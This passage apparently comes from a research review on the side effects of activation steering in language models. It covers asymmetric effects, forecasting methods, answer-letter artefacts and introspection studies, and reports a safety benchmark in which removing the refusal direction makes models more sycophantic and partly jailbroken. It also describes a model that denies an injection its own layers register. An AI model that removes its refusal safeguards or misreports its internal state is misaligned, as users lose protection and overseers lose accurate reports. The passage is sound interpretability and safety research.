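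Cosine similarity can't predict both effects in such a pair. Since cos(a, b) = cos(b, a), it gives the same prediction for the effect of A on B as for the effect of B on A. If the true effects are +0.3 and −0.3, a prediction of either sign is wrong about one of them. The same is true of any similarity measure that doesn't depend on the order of the two vectors.

Steering towards behaviour A can raise behaviour B even though steering towards B lowers A, because the direction that produces a behaviour may differ from the direction along which later layers read it. Suppose that the steering directions for A and B are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), while later layers read A along (1, −1) and B along (0.5, 1). Each steering direction raises its own behaviour, A by 1 and B by 1.1. Steering with A's direction also raises B by 0.5, but steering with B's direction changes A by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The cosine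 between the two steering directions is 0.6, so using its sign to predict both side effects would get the effect on A wrong.

Asymmetry is only part of the problem. Even where 26% of pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric measure could in principle predict 87% of the signs correctly, because it can still get one of the two right in every opposite pair. Cosine also ignores everything that later layers do to the vector. The best version of it explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and which version was best differed between models, so a researcher would need the matrix to choose one. Cosine with the refusal direction, which some researchers use as a warning of safety loss, had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal.

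Raj reached a similar conclusion with a different design. He steered seven behaviours at seven depths in four models and measured the effect on each of the other six, for a total of 1,176 measurements. The added vector was always 20% as long as a typical activation at that layer, so differences in steering strength can't explain the results. The rank correlation between the cosine and the effect was 0.29. Raj recalculated it for all 5,040 ways of assigning the seven behaviour labels, and only the true assignment gave a correlation that strong. When he ignored the signs and compared only sizes, the correlation was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The cosine therefore gives some information about the direction of an effect on another behaviour, but very little about its size.

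The size of the effects depended heavily on depth. On average, steering changed the probability of another behaviour's answer by 0.036 about 42% of the way through the model, and by 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths. In three of the four models, Raj found steering most effective close to that 42% depth. Choosing the layer with the largest intended effect may therefore mean choosing the one with the largest side effects. The cosine also changes with depth. *ORBIT* (2026) reports pairs of tone directions that are aligned at some layers and opposed at others.

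Cosine is more useful when two directions almost coincide. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) studied emotion directions in a speech model, building each direction twice from recordings of different speakers. The two versions of "angry" had a cosine of 0.65, and "angry" had a cosine of 0.60 with "surprise". For "happy", the figures were 0.60 and 0.59. "Sad" was much more distinct, as the cosine between its two versions was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion. The size of this margin separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not. A cosine of 0.60 between two emotions becomes alarming when two versions of the same emotion are barely more similar.

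### Making directions perpendicular

If overlap between steering directions caused the side effects, making the directions perpendicular should remove those effects. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this with the "Big Five" personality traits in a Llama model and a Mistral model, each with about 8 billion parameters. Their strictest method adjusts all five directions together until every pair has a cosine of essentially zero.

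A language model then rated each trait in the steered answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for Llama after the adjustment. Each number is the average rating when steering the trait up minus the average when steering it down.

| Steered trait | Effect on extraversion | Effect on agreeableness | Effect on openness | Effect on conscientiousness | Effect on neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
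| Extraversion | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.8 | −3.1 |
| Openness | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 | −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | −1.1 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 | −2.0 |
| Neuroticism | −1.6 | −3.1 | −1.4 | −2.5 | 3.3 |

If each trait could be controlled independently, only the numbers on the diagonal would be large. Instead, the openness direction changes extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changes openness. The adjustment slightly reduced some side effects, including the largest one of the openness direction, which was −3.5 before the adjustment. But the largest side effect of the agreeableness direction grew from 2.8 to 3.1 in magnitude. In the Mistral model, the adjusted neuroticism direction lowered extraversion by 1.13 and left neuroticism almost unchanged.

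The adjusted directions also seemed to make the text less fluent. Text steered towards extraversion scored 3.8 for fluency, compared with 4.9 in an earlier study by the same group. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the directions shared components that the model needs to write fluently.

These numbers probably overstate the interference. They appear to rest on only eight to ten questions per trait, and a judge could easily rate one warm, cheerful answer as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Ong and colleagues tested their judge for this kind of overlap on unsteered text, and the same test would have been valuable here.

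Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, provide cleaner evidence because they created the link between behaviours themselves. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictional characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The trained model still didn't discourage friendships when asked about them. The researchers then built a steering vector for the rubber-duck style alone. Adding it at some layers and strengths made the model discourage friendships in up to 70% of its answers. Steering never had this effect in a model that had not seen the documents.

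They then removed the component of the vector that pointed along the direction for discouraging friendships, and the side effect still reached 60%. Across the three characters they tested, the highest rates were 60% to 90% before this removal and 60% to 80% after it. Each rate is the best result from many combinations of layer and strength, and seems to come from only ten answers, so small differences between them mean little. Even so, the side effect clearly doesn't require the two directions to overlap. The more likely cause is an association that the model learned from the documents and uses in its later layers.

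### Forecasting from unsteered text

A forecast has to take account of what later layers do to a vector. Ong and colleagues built one using only ordinary, unsteered answers:

1. They collected 1,288 to 2,039 answers per model, along with the judge's scores. They recorded the activations at the layer where they would steer and at a layer four or five further on.
2. For each behaviour, they trained a linear probe r to predict the judge's score from the later activation.
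3. They fitted a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. This is an ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights.
4. To forecast a side effect, they multiplied the steering direction v by W, which gives the expected change at the later layer, and took the dot product with r.

The forecast is therefore

predicted effect = ⟨Wv, r⟩

where the angle brackets mean a dot product. For example, suppose v = (1, 0), W turns it into Wv = (0.9, −0.5), and the probe for the other behaviour is r = (0.2, 1). The prediction is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.32, so that behaviour should decrease. Without W, the dot product of v and r would be 0.2, and we would expect an increase.

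This forecast can differ between A's effect on B and B's effect on A, because it uses v for the steered behaviour and r for the measured one. It also covers effects on behaviours that nobody can steer, because a measured behaviour needs only a probe. It mainly assumes that the layers between the two points respond to an artificial change in activations much as they respond to natural variation between answers.

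The researchers compared several methods by how well each ranked the side effects of a direction whose effects had been held out. They included only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably.

| Method | What it requires | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine, adjusted for natural variation in activations | Steering directions and unsteered text | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
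| Probe without W | Unsteered text | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast | Unsteered text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar direction | A measured matrix | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | – | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The numbers are average rank correlations. The forecast was the best of the methods that need no steering, but far below the limit. A researcher who already has a matrix for the model can do better by finding the most similar direction in it and using that direction's side effects as the prediction.

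The forecast is more useful for predicting the sign of an effect. In the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, it got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. However, plain cosine got 66%, 75% and 67% right in its own top tenth, and the difference could easily be chance. The reasons to use the forecast instead of cosine are therefore its better rankings and wider coverage.

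The forecast was poor at finding the largest effects. Only about a fifth of them were in its top tenth, though it got the sign right for at least 90% of those. The behaviour being measured explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while the steered behaviour explained 5% to 15%. Listing the behaviours that usually move the most was therefore a better way to find large effects. Of the top five behaviours on such a list, 42% to 54% were among the most affected, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast. Initiative and giving examples appear repeatedly among the strongest effects in Gemma-3-4B, so it makes sense to test them regardless of the forecast.

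The forecast can also help choose between steering directions. The length of Wv roughly measures how much a direction disturbs the later layer, and it had rank correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 with the direction's average side effect. Part of this came from differences in steering strength. Controlling for these differences lowered the correlations to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer clearly different from zero.

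Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. When the researchers replaced Wv with the change that steering caused at the later layer, the rankings improved noticeably in only one of the three models. But when they retrained the probes on the measured effects of other steering directions, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The later activations therefore contain much more information about side effects than a probe trained on ordinary text can extract. Steering with a modest number of directions and training the probes on the results might be a good compromise between forecasting without any steering and measuring the full matrix.

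*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to sparse autoencoder features. Adding a small multiple αd of a feature's vector d changes another feature by approximately α(g·d), where g is the gradient of that other feature, the direction in which it increases fastest. A vector that overlaps with many of these gradients should disturb many features. Duan measured 300 features in each of four models and tried to predict, from statistics available before steering, which would have consistent effects and disturb few other features.

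The predictions worked on new text, but the benefit varied by model. In GPT-2 Small, the features that Duan's method picked out as clean were both more consistent and less disruptive. They were reliably better only on consistency in Pythia-70M and only on disruption in Llama 3.1 8B, and the benefit in Gemma 2 2B was partial. The most useful statistics also differed between models, so a forecast that works for one model needs checking before it is used for another.

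### Judges, model size and missing behaviours

In Ong and colleagues' matrix, "initiative" means whatever the language-model judge scores as initiative. A second judge from a different model family ranked answers very similarly (a correlation of 0.93), but two language models can make the same mistake. The evidence from people is weaker. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, but started from ratings drafted by a language model. Agreement with the judge reached the threshold the researchers had set, a rank correlation of 0.70, for only four behaviours: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for novices and use of analogies. Initiative and giving examples, which feature in most of the strongest effects, did not reach it.

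The models are also small, with at most 12 billion parameters. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) found asymmetric side effects in models with up to 70 billion parameters. They studied five kinds of refusal, such as refusing requests for copyrighted material and refusing to help with scams. For each kind, they removed a two-dimensional subspace (in effect, two directions at once) and measured how much this changed the model's likelihood of refusing each kind of request.

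In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, removing the subspace for one kind of refusal changed the other kinds, on average, 91% to 96% as much as the targeted kind. Removing random subspaces had 147 to 319 times less effect. Overlap between subspaces was again an unreliable predictor of the size of the side effect, with a correlation of 0.35 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.21 in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model showed a different pattern. Large side effects occurred mainly when the subspaces overlapped and the removed one was also closely tied to the model's decision to refuse or comply. These results suggest that side effects don't disappear with scale. But the five behaviours tested were all kinds of refusal, which are bound to be related, so the results don't show how entangled unrelated behaviours are in large models.

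No list of behaviours is complete. The 67 behaviours leave out some, such as mathematical ability and social bias, which Yang and colleagues include in SteerScope, and the prompts don't test resistance to jailbreaks. An empty entry in the matrix doesn't prove there was no effect, because the design could miss effects smaller than about 0.1 points.

Testing a longer list of behaviours would not necessarily catch links like the one between rubber ducks and friendship, which nobody would think to test. Such links can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added a second set of documents, about a character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. No document mentioned both the rubber-duck style and whisky, but after fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its answers to questions designed to test for this link.

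They also found that asking for the target behaviour in a prompt is an easy way to look for hidden links between behaviours. When a prompt asked for one of a character's two habits without mentioning the other, the other appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. A researcher could do the same before steering and read a varied sample of the answers for unexpected behaviour.

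## Other explanations for a change in the target score

Steering can change the target score without changing the target behaviour in the intended way, much as the mice with activated mossy cells fought less because they were having seizures. A direction may make the model prefer a particular answer letter, damage its writing, or work only in multiple-choice tests. The model may also react to the disturbance itself. Showing that a direction changes the score more than a random vector doesn't rule out these explanations, because a direction that only makes the model choose the letter C can easily pass that test.

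### Following the answer letters

Many researchers use multiple-choice questions both to build a steering direction and to test it. If the desired answer is always labelled C, the direction may do little more than raise the probability that the model outputs the letter C.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with NormBank, a data set of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking food on a boat, for example, is taboo for an engineer and expected of a chef. The researchers built steering directions for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using questions in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected. Each direction pushes from one label towards another, such as taboo to expected. They then kept the direction, layer and strength fixed and changed only what the letters meant in the test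 questions.

Suppose the letters are reassigned so that A means expected, B means taboo and C means normal. If the effect of the taboo-to-expected direction depends on what the letters mean, steering along it should raise A relative to B. If the effect depends on the letters themselves, steering should still raise C relative to A.

| Meanings of A, B and C in the test | Effect along the original letters | Effect along the meanings |
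|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The numbers are changes in log odds, averaged over the models and directions, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length. With the original letters, steering multiplied the odds of the target answer by about 100. After the letters changed meaning, steering still multiplied the odds of the old target letter by about 30 on average, but it multiplied the odds of the answer with the intended meaning by only about 1.3. Testing only the original format would have made the intervention look very effective.

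Misunderstanding of the new letters probably does not explain this result. Without steering, all four models classified the behaviours better than chance under every assignment. The letter effect was also larger than the meaning effect on the items that a model got right under all six assignments.

Much of the letter effect arises because the researchers recorded the activations just before the answer, after the model had read the options. When they recorded them before the question and options appeared, the letter effect, measured as a difference in probability, fell from 0.218 to 0.004. But the effect on meaning also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, so avoiding the artefact left very little steering of any kind.

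The letter effect also depends on depth. With vectors of equal length, it rose from 0.065 halfway through the models to 0.215 three-quarters of the way through. At the halfway point, the effect on meaning was larger than the letter effect.

On Social Chemistry 101, a data set of actions that people judge as bad, ok or good, the average effect on meaning exceeded the letter effect under all five reassignments. But Gao and colleagues steered three of the four models at earlier layers in this test, so the change of layer could explain the different result as well as the change of data set could. On a third data set, about whether one sentence follows from another, the effect of steering tracked the letters in three models and the meanings in Qwen.

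*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports a direction that keeps more of its effect when the answer labels change. The direction was built from Yes/No questions about whether an answer was correct, then tested with the letters A and B. One unit of steering raised the "correct" response relative to the "incorrect" one by 2.39 logits with Yes and No, by 1.30 when A meant correct, and by 0.46 when B meant correct. If a preference for A raises the second figure and lowers the third by the same amount, meaning accounts for about 0.88 logits and the preference for A for about 0.42. At 90% depth, the effect when B meant correct became slightly negative, which fits the finding that late layers favour letters.

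Balancing the letters in the examples doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised which letter stood for the desired behaviour and tested 40 data sets. Steering still often worked much better when the desired answer was one particular letter, and that letter varied by data set. On several data sets, steering also moved almost half of the items in the wrong direction, which an average would hide.

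A similar artefact can arise when a model's mistakes all involve the same label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that judged whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. When they failed on contradictions, they almost always answered "entailment". Subtracting the activations for failures from those for successes therefore gives a vector that mostly pushes the model towards the word "contradiction". One such vector cut accuracy on entailment items to 44.2%. Researchers can detect this by testing items where the other label is correct, as Luo and colleagues did to detect a direction that made the model contradict users who were right.

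### Damaged output

Steering that stops a model from writing sensible text also stops it from writing biased or sycophantic text. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 requests and answers 20. After steering, it refuses 30, answers 25 and produces nonsense for the other 45. The refusal rate has fallen by 50 percentage points, but the model answers only 5 more requests. Researchers can detect this problem by scoring refusals and usable answers separately.

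A similar error can occur even when the output is readable. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models against social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs as intended in pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text, but it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. This difference was not visible in the overall score.

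An overall score can improve even if the model produces as many stereotypes as before. Suppose a model's completions are 45% stereotyped, 35% counter-stereotyped and 20% unrelated to either, and the score is the counter-stereotyped share. One intervention changes the shares to 35%, 45% and 20%, and another changes them to 45%, 45% and 10%. Both raise the score by 10 percentage points, but the second leaves the stereotyped share at 45%. Reporting all three shares would distinguish the two interventions.

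Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning compresses activations into fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more. Whether or not they are right, their result is a good reason to repeat these tests on the fine-tuned version of a model, which is the one people usually deploy.

Excluding failed outputs can hide damage from steering, even when researchers check for it. Raj had four models write free-form answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, with negative steering, no steering and positive steering. In 12 of the 288 sets of three answers, at least one answer was unfinished after 4,096 tokens, and he removed the whole set before scoring. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, which failed on seven of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal and on five of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Raj reports these counts, and without them the average scores would make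 steering in Llama 3.1 look more stable than it was.

Yang and colleagues avoid exclusions by scoring relevance separately from the target. An answer gets 0 if it is unrelated to the instruction, 1 if it is minimally or indirectly related, and 2 if it is clearly related. But according to *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, many steering papers don't measure the loss of performance at all, or measure it in ways that underestimate it.

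### Multiple choice and free-form answers

A change in multiple-choice answers may not carry over to what the model writes, even if the letters are balanced and the text is fluent. Raj chose his steering settings for their effect in multiple choice. In the free-form test described earlier, only sycophancy rose when he steered towards it and fell when he steered away. Hallucination rose in both cases. Steering away from refusal lowered its score from 2.62 to 2.25 on the same scale from 0 to 4, but steering towards it also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51.

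The hallucination directions worked on new questions as long as the format stayed the same. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that Raj ran with two options per question, they moved the answers the intended way in seven of eight cases. The main problem therefore seems to be the change to free-form answers. A two-option test only compares the probabilities of prewritten answers, whereas a free-form answer gives the model hundreds of chances to invent something. Any disturbance might make it do so more often, which would explain why steering with either sign raised hallucination.

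Gao and colleagues also compared the two formats, using published directions for the same three behaviours in two Llama 2 models. Their judges scored free-form answers from 0 to 10. Steering towards hallucination raised the hallucination score in both formats, by 1.60 points in free-form answers. Steering towards sycophancy raised the free-form score by 1.11 points but didn't raise the multiple-choice score. Steering towards refusal had a large effect on the multiple-choice score but no clear effect on the free-form score (−0.13, 95% interval −0.54 to 0.18).

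The two studies disagree about hallucination. Raj did not check his judge against human ratings, while Gao and colleagues checked theirs on 180 answers and found close agreement (a correlation of 0.93). But the studies also used different models and steering strengths, so the judge may not explain the disagreement. In both studies, steering towards refusal failed to make the models refuse more in their own words. Multiple choice can also miss a real effect, since a researcher who relied on it would have discarded a sycophancy direction that worked.

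### Reactions to the steering itself

A model's later layers may detect that its activations are unusual, and the model may behave differently as a result. For instance, if it became more cautious, many unrelated vectors could raise its caution score.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models can report such disturbances. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added a vector for a concept such as "dust" or "poetry". A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

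Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain the result.

In most trials, the model failed to detect the injection. With weak steering, it usually reported nothing unusual, and with strong steering, it often talked about the concept without reporting an injection. One answer under a vector for "ocean" was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Detection was much rarer when the prompt didn't explain the experiment and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual. Its answers then suggested detection in 2 of 50 trials.

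*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, the models reported an injection in 4% to 54% of coherent answers, and in none of the 80 trials without one. They were much worse at naming the concept, and 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". This suggests that the models detect a disturbance but not what it represents, and then guess.

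Some of these reports are probably false. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials. It reported injections more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some detection is real at these layers.

A model can also detect an injection internally without reporting it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Introspection* that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied an injection even though its middle layers carried a clear signal of it. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

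Refusal training may be one reason for the denials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Both increases are off-target effects of a very common intervention.

A model that can detect steering doesn't necessarily resist it better. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned models to detect steering, and the best one recognised 95.5% of injections of new concepts. On a test of factual questions, steering changed these models' answers 4 to 25 percentage points more than before the training.

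Models sometimes recover from steering without special training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering was still on.

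Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved on their first attempt in less than 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, because weak steering left little to correct and strong steering made the text incoherent.

Much of this self-correction may happen because the model can detect the problem from the text already in its answer. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time. It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards. Under the same steering, text that followed a real correction improved 2.1 times as much as text that followed an on-topic passage of equal length supplied by the researchers.

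This qualifies the earlier comparison with animals. A model's weights can't adapt while it runs, but the text it has already written can help it compensate later in the same answer. An average over the whole answer may therefore hide an effect that is strong early and weak later, as happened with the monkeys in the study by Fetsch and colleagues. Compensation could also weaken steering meant to make a model safer.

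None of these experiments shows that a model refused more or flattered less because it had detected steering. Visible reactions seem too rare to explain most large effects. If a model visibly reacts in 4% of its answers, those reactions can change its refusal rate by at most 4 percentage points. Reactions that don't appear in the text could be more common.

Random vectors are a weak control for the possibility that the model detects the steering, because models detect them less easily than concept vectors. Lindsey had to make them four times as long as the concept vectors in the main experiment, and even then Opus 4.1 detected only 9 in 100. A vector for an unrelated concept, matched on KL divergence, is a better comparison. If it changes the target score just as much, the effect doesn't depend on the concept. If it is just as detectable but doesn't change the score, detection is an unlikely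 explanation.

### Matching claims to results

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a model's internals by the evidence they need, using Judea Pearl's causal ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals. For example, if activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. If adding a vector there changes the refusal rate, the researcher can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the researcher has found the model's refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks.

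The counterfactual rung concerns a single case, such as whether a certain change would have made the model refuse a prompt it answered. A researcher can rerun that prompt with steering, but the result applies only to that prompt unless the researcher also has a causal model.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This estimate is rough because it depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes".

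For steering, the explanations above lead to the following limits.

| Result | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises in the original answer format and beats control directions | Adding this vector raises the score in this format | The vector affects the concept in its name |
| The effect stays with the old letters after they change meaning | The vector changes the model's preference between letters | The vector changes the model's judgement |
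| The effect follows the meanings, but only in multiple choice | The vector changes which of the given answers the model prefers | The vector changes what the model writes |
| The score falls and unusable answers increase | Steering at this strength damages the output | The vector reduces the behaviour |
| Both signs move the score the same way | Disturbing the model along this line changes the behaviour | The vector can turn the behaviour up and down |
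| An equally detectable vector for another concept has the same effect | Disturbances of this kind change the behaviour | The effect depends on the concept |
| Free-form answers change in the intended direction with each sign, stay relevant, and change more than with any control | The vector controls the behaviour on prompts like those tested | The model itself uses this direction to produce the behaviour |

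Joshi and colleagues call a vector that passes the last of these tests a "control handle". To argue that the model represents honesty along that vector, a researcher would also have to show that its effect carries over to different kinds of input, is specific to a limited part of the activation space, and ideally combines predictably with the model's other computations. It would be even harder to show that the vector is the only such direction, because many different vectors reproduced most of the anti-sycophancy effect in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

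## Side effects of steering toward safer behaviour

A steering vector can change its target behaviour as intended and still make a model less safe in other ways. Steering against sycophancy is a poor safeguard if it also makes the model easier to jailbreak. Several research groups have therefore steered one safety behaviour and measured the effect on others.

### A benchmark of nine safety perspectives

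*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) combines 18 data sets into a benchmark with nine "perspectives" on safety, counting bias and hallucination as two perspectives each.

- Refusal: declining harmful requests.
- Bias: choosing stereotyped answers (implicit), or agreeing with toxic statements about a group (explicit).
- Hallucination: contradicting a text in the prompt (intrinsic), or making claims that no source supports (extrinsic).
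- Social behaviours: sycophancy, favouring particular brands, posing as human, and trying to keep the user talking.
- Reasoning: science and expert-level questions.
- Epistemic integrity: avoiding common misconceptions, and not altering an opinion that the user only asked to have reworded.
- Normative judgement: simple moral dilemmas and political opinions.

The researchers steered three models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with five methods, two that remove a direction and three that add one. For each method, they tried a range of layers and, when adding a direction, whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. They discarded any setting that raised the KL divergence on ordinary instructions above 0.1, then kept the one that moved the target furthest on validation questions.

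In the main experiments, the researchers steered models to reduce refusal, hallucination and bias. Reducing refusal made the models less safe. The researchers didn't test increasing refusal because earlier work had found that adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse everything. The unsteered models also complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, which left little room for improvement.

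Two formulas summarise each experiment:

Effectiveness = mean of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

Entanglement = √(mean of (y′ − y)²)

Here y is the score on a data set before steering and y′ the score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The first mean covers the data sets for the target, and the second covers all the others. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, so raising accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85 gives an effectiveness of 0.25. For refusal, the score is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, so an effectiveness of 1 would mean that the model never refuses them.

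Entanglement is the root mean square of the changes in other behaviours' scores, so large changes get extra weight. Suppose steering changes four other scores by −0.10, +0.02, 0 and 0. The average absolute change is 0.03, but the entanglement is √(0.0104/4), or about 0.05. If all four scores had changed by 0.03, the entanglement would have been 0.03.

Even so, the formula can understate a serious failure. If one of 16 scores fell by 0.76 and the others stayed the same, the entanglement would be only 0.19. The formula also treats improvements and losses alike.

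### Removing refusal did the most damage

This table gives the entanglement in percentage points, combined over the three models and five methods. It leaves out political opinions, for which neither direction counts as safer.

| Behaviour measured | Removing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
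| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Removing refusal had the largest side effects, especially on social behaviours, where the models became more sycophantic and did more to keep users talking. Steering against hallucination or bias, which is closer to what a developer would want, had smaller side effects, the largest being a 6.9-point change in moral judgement.

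Reasoning barely changed in any of these experiments. A developer who checked only reasoning would have missed the changes in moral judgement and social behaviours, which were several times larger.

Siu and colleagues also separated harmful side effects from beneficial ones. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes also tended to be larger, accounting for 84% of the sum of squared changes. The main exception was epistemic integrity, which improved more than it worsened when the researchers removed refusal.

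Individual experiments produced much larger changes than these averages. The biggest loss on a social behaviour was 76 points, and removing refusal lowered moral judgement by up to 26 points. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by up to 25 points to the right and 28 to the left. Steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma's answers left and Llama's right. The conference abstract of *SteeringSafety* gives 21 and 19 points for the political shifts, so their exact size is uncertain.

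The political results have a further weakness. Gemma failed to give a valid answer to 35% of the questions and Llama to 67%, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters instead. Gao and colleagues showed that steering can change a model's preference between letters without changing its judgements about social norms, and the same could happen with political views.

The social results are also imprecise. A language model judged the answers to about 110 prompts for each behaviour. In earlier work, its agreement with people averaged 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge of refusals scored 0.92. Siu and colleagues therefore treat the social results as trends. They also limited written answers to 64 tokens, which would hide any side effect that appears later in an answer.

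### Improving one safety behaviour can worsen another

In an additional experiment, Siu and colleagues steered the models towards better moral judgement. Qwen hardly improved, but Llama improved by up to 21.2%. With two of the methods, Llama also became less likely to contradict a text in the prompt. However, both kinds of bias increased, and so did unsupported claims. Developers might not test for increased bias, because few would expect it in a more moral model.

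Closely related behaviours can also move in opposite directions. In one version of the Qwen experiments, reducing implicit bias sometimes increased explicit bias. Anthropic's *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024) reported a similar problem, in which steering with a feature linked to gender bias also changed the model's age bias.

The worst case that Siu and colleagues describe came from steering Llama against intrinsic hallucination with no limit on KL divergence. The model became partly jailbroken, less moral and far more explicitly biased, even though the method steered only on prompts that resembled the target task, a precaution meant to reduce side effects. More generally, removing the KL limit often more than doubled the entanglement of refusal and hallucination steering. The limit is worth having, but a low KL divergence on ordinary instructions doesn't guarantee safety. Every result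 in the table above came from settings that met the limit or needed no such correction.

Side effects also depend on how the researcher builds and applies the vector. In Llama, steering to reduce extrinsic hallucination also reduced intrinsic hallucination when the vector was the main direction of variation, but increased it when the vector was a difference of averages. Testing one vector for safety therefore doesn't show that another vector with the same purpose is safe.

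Siu and colleagues compare methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement, which has the same weakness as the selectivity index. One method scored above 7 for bias in Gemma and Qwen, among the best ratios in the study, although no method achieved even 20% of the possible improvement in bias. The separate effectiveness and entanglement scores are more useful. Building a vector and running the full set of tests takes only one to three hours on a single graphics processor.

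### Fewer needless refusals, but weaker resistance to jailbreaks

In the table above, steering against hallucination or bias changed refusal by less than a point. However, the benchmark uses plain harmful requests, which these models almost always refuse. Experiments by Goyal and Daumé show why results on such requests can be falsely reassuring.

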